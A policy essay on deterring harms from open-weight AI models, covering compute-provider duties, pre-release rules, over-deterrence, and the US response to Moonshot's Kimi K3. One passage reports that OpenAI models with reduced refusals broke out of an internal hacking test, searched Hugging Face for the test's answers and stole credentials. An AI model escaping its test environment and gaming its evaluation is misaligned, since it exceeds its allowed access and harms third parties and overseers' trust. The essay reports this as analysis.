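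For compute providers, a narrow duty may be worthwhile even though the broad one is not. Suppose a provider checks only customers who rent enough chips to run the largest models, which costs $2 million and initially prevents $8 million of harm. If the chance of compliance and the displacement are the same as under the broad duty, the net benefit would be $2.2 million instead of −$1.6 million. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) recommends a similar risk-based approach to sanctions, including identity checks on customers and tools that estimate their location. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) instead proposes logging training runs and capping the computing power available to customers whose work nobody has verified. A cap would hardly affect someone who strips safeguards, because that takes little computing power.

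Among fine-tuners, prosecutors should concentrate on those who intend to help criminals, such as someone who advertises a model for extortion. Imprisoning one fine-tuner would do little to reduce the supply of models without safeguards, so the main purpose would be to deter others. Requiring intent also spares people who weaken safeguards by accident.

### Why the rule has to come before the release

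A penalty announced after release can affect only the developer's next model, and some precautions require notice before training. Filtering, which accounts for $30 million of the $40 million of harm the developer could prevent, must happen before training. If the penalty were announced after training but before release, the developer could still test the model and release it in stages, but those measures would prevent only $10 million of harm.

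Developers also have to believe the threat. Polinsky and Shavell note that people respond to the penalty they expect, which may differ from the real one, and that they may take time to notice better enforcement. A state should therefore publish the required tests, the size of the fines and a start date that gives developers time to train a model under the new rule. A Senate draft from September 2026 would also act before release, by creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

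Improvised pressure on closed models may worsen the problem with open ones by giving developers a reason to publish their weights. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes a June 2026 executive order that created a nominally voluntary pre-release review of powerful models. Within weeks, the government had used it to delay models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenMined, which promotes its own technology as an alternative to both open and closed models, cites reporting that this pressure is pushing some developers towards open weights, because nobody can make them switch off a published model.

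### How to recognise over-deterrence

A threat over-deters when it stops activity that was worth more than the harm it caused, or leads to precautions that cost more than they save. One sign of over-deterrence would be that developers had stopped publishing models that would have passed the required tests. A fall in the number of new open models would be weaker evidence, because the threat is supposed to stop some releases. A researcher could compare developers within the state's reach with those outside it, before and after the announcement.

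Signs would appear at the other links too. Hosts might delete medical or security models in bulk, and uploaders might win most of their appeals. Compute providers might turn away small or foreign customers because refusing them costs less than checking them. Companies might also pay for far more testing than the law requires, which Polinsky and Shavell attribute to companies' fear that a court will wrongly find them at fault.

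The lost benefits are harder to observe, since nobody records what people would have done with a model that was never released. Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in is a rare documented example of how useful an open model can be. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems and stole credentials. The security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

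The team then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. It recommends that defenders have a capable model ready before an attack. A few days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

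Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but the benefit was real. The disclosure also includes a caution that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

The day after Forlini's article, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker had been a combination of its own models. The company had reduced the models' refusals for an internal hacking test, and they broke out of the test to look for its answers on Hugging Face. Keeping weights private therefore did not prevent this attack.

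The episode supports allowing the base model's release more than it supports tolerating stripped copies, because Hugging Face used Z.AI's original version. It also shows a drawback of filtering, since the model might have been much less useful to the investigators if Z.AI had removed everything about hacking from the training data.

How much Hugging Face would have lost without GLM-5.2 depends on what else it could have used. It might have managed with an older open model, or it might have spent days on the analysis instead of hours. OpenAI has since admitted the company to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. If such programmes approved defenders before an attack, deterring an open release would harm them less. But defenders would still need the provider's permission, and some would have to send the provider their attack logs.

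## The American response to Kimi K3, link by link

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and promised to publish the model's weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that three independent rankings placed K3 first, second and third, respectively. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

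On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of copying abilities from an Anthropic model. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Fable 5. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used more of these chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Stan explains that American rules bar the sale of such chips to Chinese companies. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

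The accusation soon widened to include more companies. In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026), The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale".

### The dispute over distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains another model to answer in the same way. This does not require the first model's weights. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Kratsios accepted that legitimate distillation is fair. He objected to Moonshot's alleged methods, which included a platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

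Distillation is not itself illegal, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing models. Henderson and Lemley doubted that courts would enforce such terms, so Anthropic might struggle to win a lawsuit even if it could bring Moonshot to court.

It is unclear how much distillation contributed to K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the theft claim and to K3's own technical innovations. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would gain if the government restricted K3.

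A rough calculation gives both sides some support. Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, together harvested 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total was 16 billion, about 0.1 per cent of the 15 trillion used to train the model in the invented case. But a strong model's worked solutions can teach far more per token than ordinary web pages, so the copying may still have been important.

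Moonshot did not respond to The Next Web's request for comment in July. In talks with the Americans that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

### Blacklisting the developers

The US government had prepared to punish a Chinese developer well before K3. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the administration then held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, a separate complaint from distillation or misuse by strangers.

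China's foreign ministry objects to such listings in general. Its spokesman Lin Jian responded to the Reuters report by urging the United States to stop politicising trade and technology, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

Congress has also pressed for penalties on developers. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes an April bill that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and to consider blacklisting or sanctioning them.

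After Bessent's warning, Uren thought some Chinese technology companies were certain to join the Entity List. On 25 November the Commerce Department added seven companies, but neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek was among them. All seven are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, and three carry the name of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over Nvidia chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips, but did not say that any had done so. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

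Listing Moonshot might not hurt it much. A listing would not stop Americans from downloading K3, and Moonshot already can't legally buy the best American chips. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. A listing could still cut Moonshot off from some less restricted chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

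Bessent made his threat five days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, so the company still had time to keep them private. It evidently published them anyway, since Hedlin later counted K3 among the most capable open-weight models. The threat could not have changed how Moonshot trained K3, and neither Bessent nor Kratsios had offered to drop the matter if the weights stayed private.

### Restricting rented chips

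The government acted most forcefully against companies that supply computing. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts chips for data centres serving Chinese companies remotely. Since 2009 the department had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If Moonshot only rented GB300s in Thailand, the rental may have been lawful in July, but acquiring the servers would have been a separate legal question.

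The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to certain companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargo list covers more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

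Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's operations per second and the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's older H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40 per cent use, those chips could train the invented model, which needs 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in eight months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The threshold is therefore a serious obstacle to training the largest models but not mid-sized ones.

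A Chinese company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its work among data centres that operate as one network, because the rule counts their combined computing power. The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for another purpose and later starts serving Chinese customers. Centres that were already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports.

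Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. These duties suit compute providers because they can ask about ownership more easily than they can observe what a customer's software does. But a provider that investigates in good faith may still miss a parent company hidden behind several others.

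The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk of diversion. It exempts sales to qualifying American-headquartered companies in those countries if the seller reports them.

The government also formally abolished the 2025 control on private model weights, which had never been enforced. Its policy thus moved further from controlling models towards controlling chips.

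### Discouraging buyers

The government directly controls its own purchases, and lawmakers have proposed restricting them. The Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using Moonshot's models and anything derived from them. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of 2025, would apply to every federal agency. Under it, agencies could use AI from companies such as DeepSeek only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. Another House bill, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), concerns buyers of Chinese models and companies that build on those models.

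So far, private companies have mostly faced scrutiny. *The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (2026) reports that two House committees opened a joint investigation as American companies turned to cheaper Chinese models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

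Companies choose Chinese models for data privacy as well as price. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) explained that even major American companies use these models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A warning about Chinese models would persuade more of these companies if they had an equally good American open model to switch to.

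A procurement ban need not be a punishment, because the government can decline to buy K3 without proving that Moonshot copied anything, just as it can reject a car it considers unsafe. But the ban would also affect American companies that build on K3 and had nothing to do with how Moonshot trained it.

### Leaving hosts and inference providers alone

The companies that bring Chinese models to most users have largely escaped punishment. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick and two co-authors (2026) count at least 16 inference providers based outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon's Bedrock service. Many of these providers rent American-owned data centres full of American chips, and Nvidia publishes resources to help companies run Chinese models on its hardware.

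The November rule probably does not reach this business. The rule applies according to who receives the computing, and an American provider that runs DeepSeek's model for a Brazilian bank is not supplying a Chinese company. If DeepSeek itself rented the same machines to serve the same bank, the rule could apply. The rule may therefore lead customers to switch from Chinese developers' own services to American companies running the same models.

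None of the measures described here requires Hugging Face to remove K3 or any other Chinese model. A ban on open-source models, which the Trump administration was reportedly considering in July, might require that, but it would face the legal exemption for informational materials.

### Explaining the choice of targets

The tests used for the invented case explain part of this pattern, once the harm in question is copying.

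| Link | Control over the copying | Blame for it | American reach | Where the activity could go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Chose how to train K3 | High, if the accusations are true | Mostly indirect, through chips and finance | Other Chinese developers |
| Foreign data centres | Can refuse Chinese customers, which hinders training | Depends on what they knew | Strong, because they need American chips | Smaller sites or Chinese chips |
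| American buyers | None, but can choose another model | None | Direct | Buyers in other countries |
| Inference providers | None, but can stop serving the model | None | Direct for American companies | Foreign providers or customers' own servers |

Reach best explains the focus on data centres. A Malaysian operator that wants Nvidia's next chips has a strong reason to obey the Commerce Department, while Moonshot can ignore an American fine. Blame explains much less, because the government has apparently spared the party it accuses of the copying and placed new duties on companies that may have followed its earlier advice.

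Acting against data centres also risks less displacement if Chinese companies have no good substitute for American chips. Experts disagree about that. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee that Chinese chips are falling further behind, while Stout thinks the gap is narrowing and China's abundant electricity can partly make up for weaker chips. Bresnick adds that China cannot make enough advanced chips even for its own companies. This shortage supports Feith's view for the next year or two, but a long restriction would give Chinese manufacturers more customers and more reason to catch up.

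Chip controls and blacklisting would not directly prevent distillation, since a developer can copy a model's answers with very little computing power. As Stout points out, the alleged copying went through Anthropic's own service, so a government concerned only with copying would probably have started by helping American developers share information about suspicious accounts.

Fear of retaliation is one rival explanation. It fits the reported reason for shelving the 2025 listings and would also explain why the November listings named companies in Southeast Asia. The listing of an Alibaba subsidiary is some evidence against it, but a small company in Singapore is a much safer target than Alibaba itself.

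Another is trade protection. Lohn told the commission that cheap Chinese models undercut American AI services and weaken the leverage the United States would have as the world's technology supplier. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The proposed procurement bans also exclude models based on their origin, regardless of their safeguards.

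But if the US government mainly wanted to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition, it would have stopped American inference providers from selling access to Chinese models. It has not done so, perhaps because Amazon and Nvidia profit from that business. American companies do not all have the same interests. Stout adds that a formal complaint of dumping, or selling below cost to damage foreign competitors, would be hard to sustain, because a laboratory that gives away its weights can't easily raise prices later to recover its losses.

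The November rule may also have had little to do with K3. Commerce opened its investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Bresnick describes the rule as largely a response to the Megaspeed scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and does not mention Moonshot. The best explanation is probably a combination of the government's long-standing aim of restricting Chinese computing, a scandal that exposed a gap, and a reason to avoid a direct confrontation with Beijing.

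### A complaint about copying and rivalry

In the invented case, criminals take $100 million a year from their victims. The main complaint about K3 is that Moonshot copied an American product and now competes with it, and the harm from that is much harder to measure.

Suppose customers who paid Anthropic $200 million a year switch to K3 and pay other companies $50 million a year to run it. Anthropic loses $200 million in annual revenue, but the customers save $150 million. A fine that counted all of Anthropic's lost revenue as harm would be far too high. The more serious loss would be any research that Anthropic could no longer afford, or no longer thought worth doing because competitors would copy the results.

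Ball argues that open-weight models in general discourage investment in the most advanced AI. Stout replies that customers will keep paying for better models, and that Linux, a free operating system that replicates many functions of Windows, became a foundation for profitable cloud businesses. This answers Ball's claim well but is a weaker defence of covert copying, because Linux's programmers wrote their own code, while a company that distils a competitor's model avoids part of the development cost.

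The threat of sanctions gives Moonshot no reason to do more safety work, because that work would not reduce its chance of being punished. A Chinese laboratory that distilled Claude and then spent a year making its own model safe would still risk sanctions. Kratsios would have had no reason to accuse a laboratory that used lawful chips and distilled nothing, even if it released a dangerous model without testing it.

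The two concerns overlap. Someone will probably strip the safeguards from K3, as people have with thousands of other models, and more computing power lets Chinese developers release more capable models. The November rule could therefore reduce future misuse by slowing those developers, but it would slow careful and careless developers equally.

### What would show that the choice worked

If restricting data centres was the right choice, Chinese developers that depended on foreign computing should fall behind those that trained mainly on chips in China. Both groups can distil the same American models and hire from the same universities, so comparing them would help isolate the rule's effect. Models already in training when the rule began would provide little evidence, and useful results are unlikely before late 2027.

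The overall gap between Chinese and American models is a cruder measure. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, though it examined Chinese models released before K3. A wider gap would be encouraging for the Commerce Department, but faster progress at American companies could also cause it. If Chinese developers kept pace by using many unconnected data centres below the threshold or switching to Huawei's chips, the restriction would have moved the activity elsewhere.

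If the measures against distillation worked, the number of copied exchanges would fall across all the American developers. A fall at Anthropic alone might only mean the copying had moved to a less watchful competitor, and a fall in detected accounts might mean Moonshot had got better at hiding them. A procurement ban would be easier to assess, because researchers could compare companies that sell to the government with similar ones that don't. If both groups moved away from Chinese models at the same rate, the ban probably wasn't the cause.

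Fewer open releases from China would be ambiguous evidence that the American threats had worked. Uren reports that Beijing is considering its own export limits on open-weight models, and he suspects that the Chinese government will grow uncomfortable letting anyone download increasingly dangerous ones. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights because of a Chinese rule, the American threats might have had nothing to do with it. For victims of fraud and hacking, the important results would be whether criminals got less help from Moonshot's next model than from K3, and whether they switched to another model.
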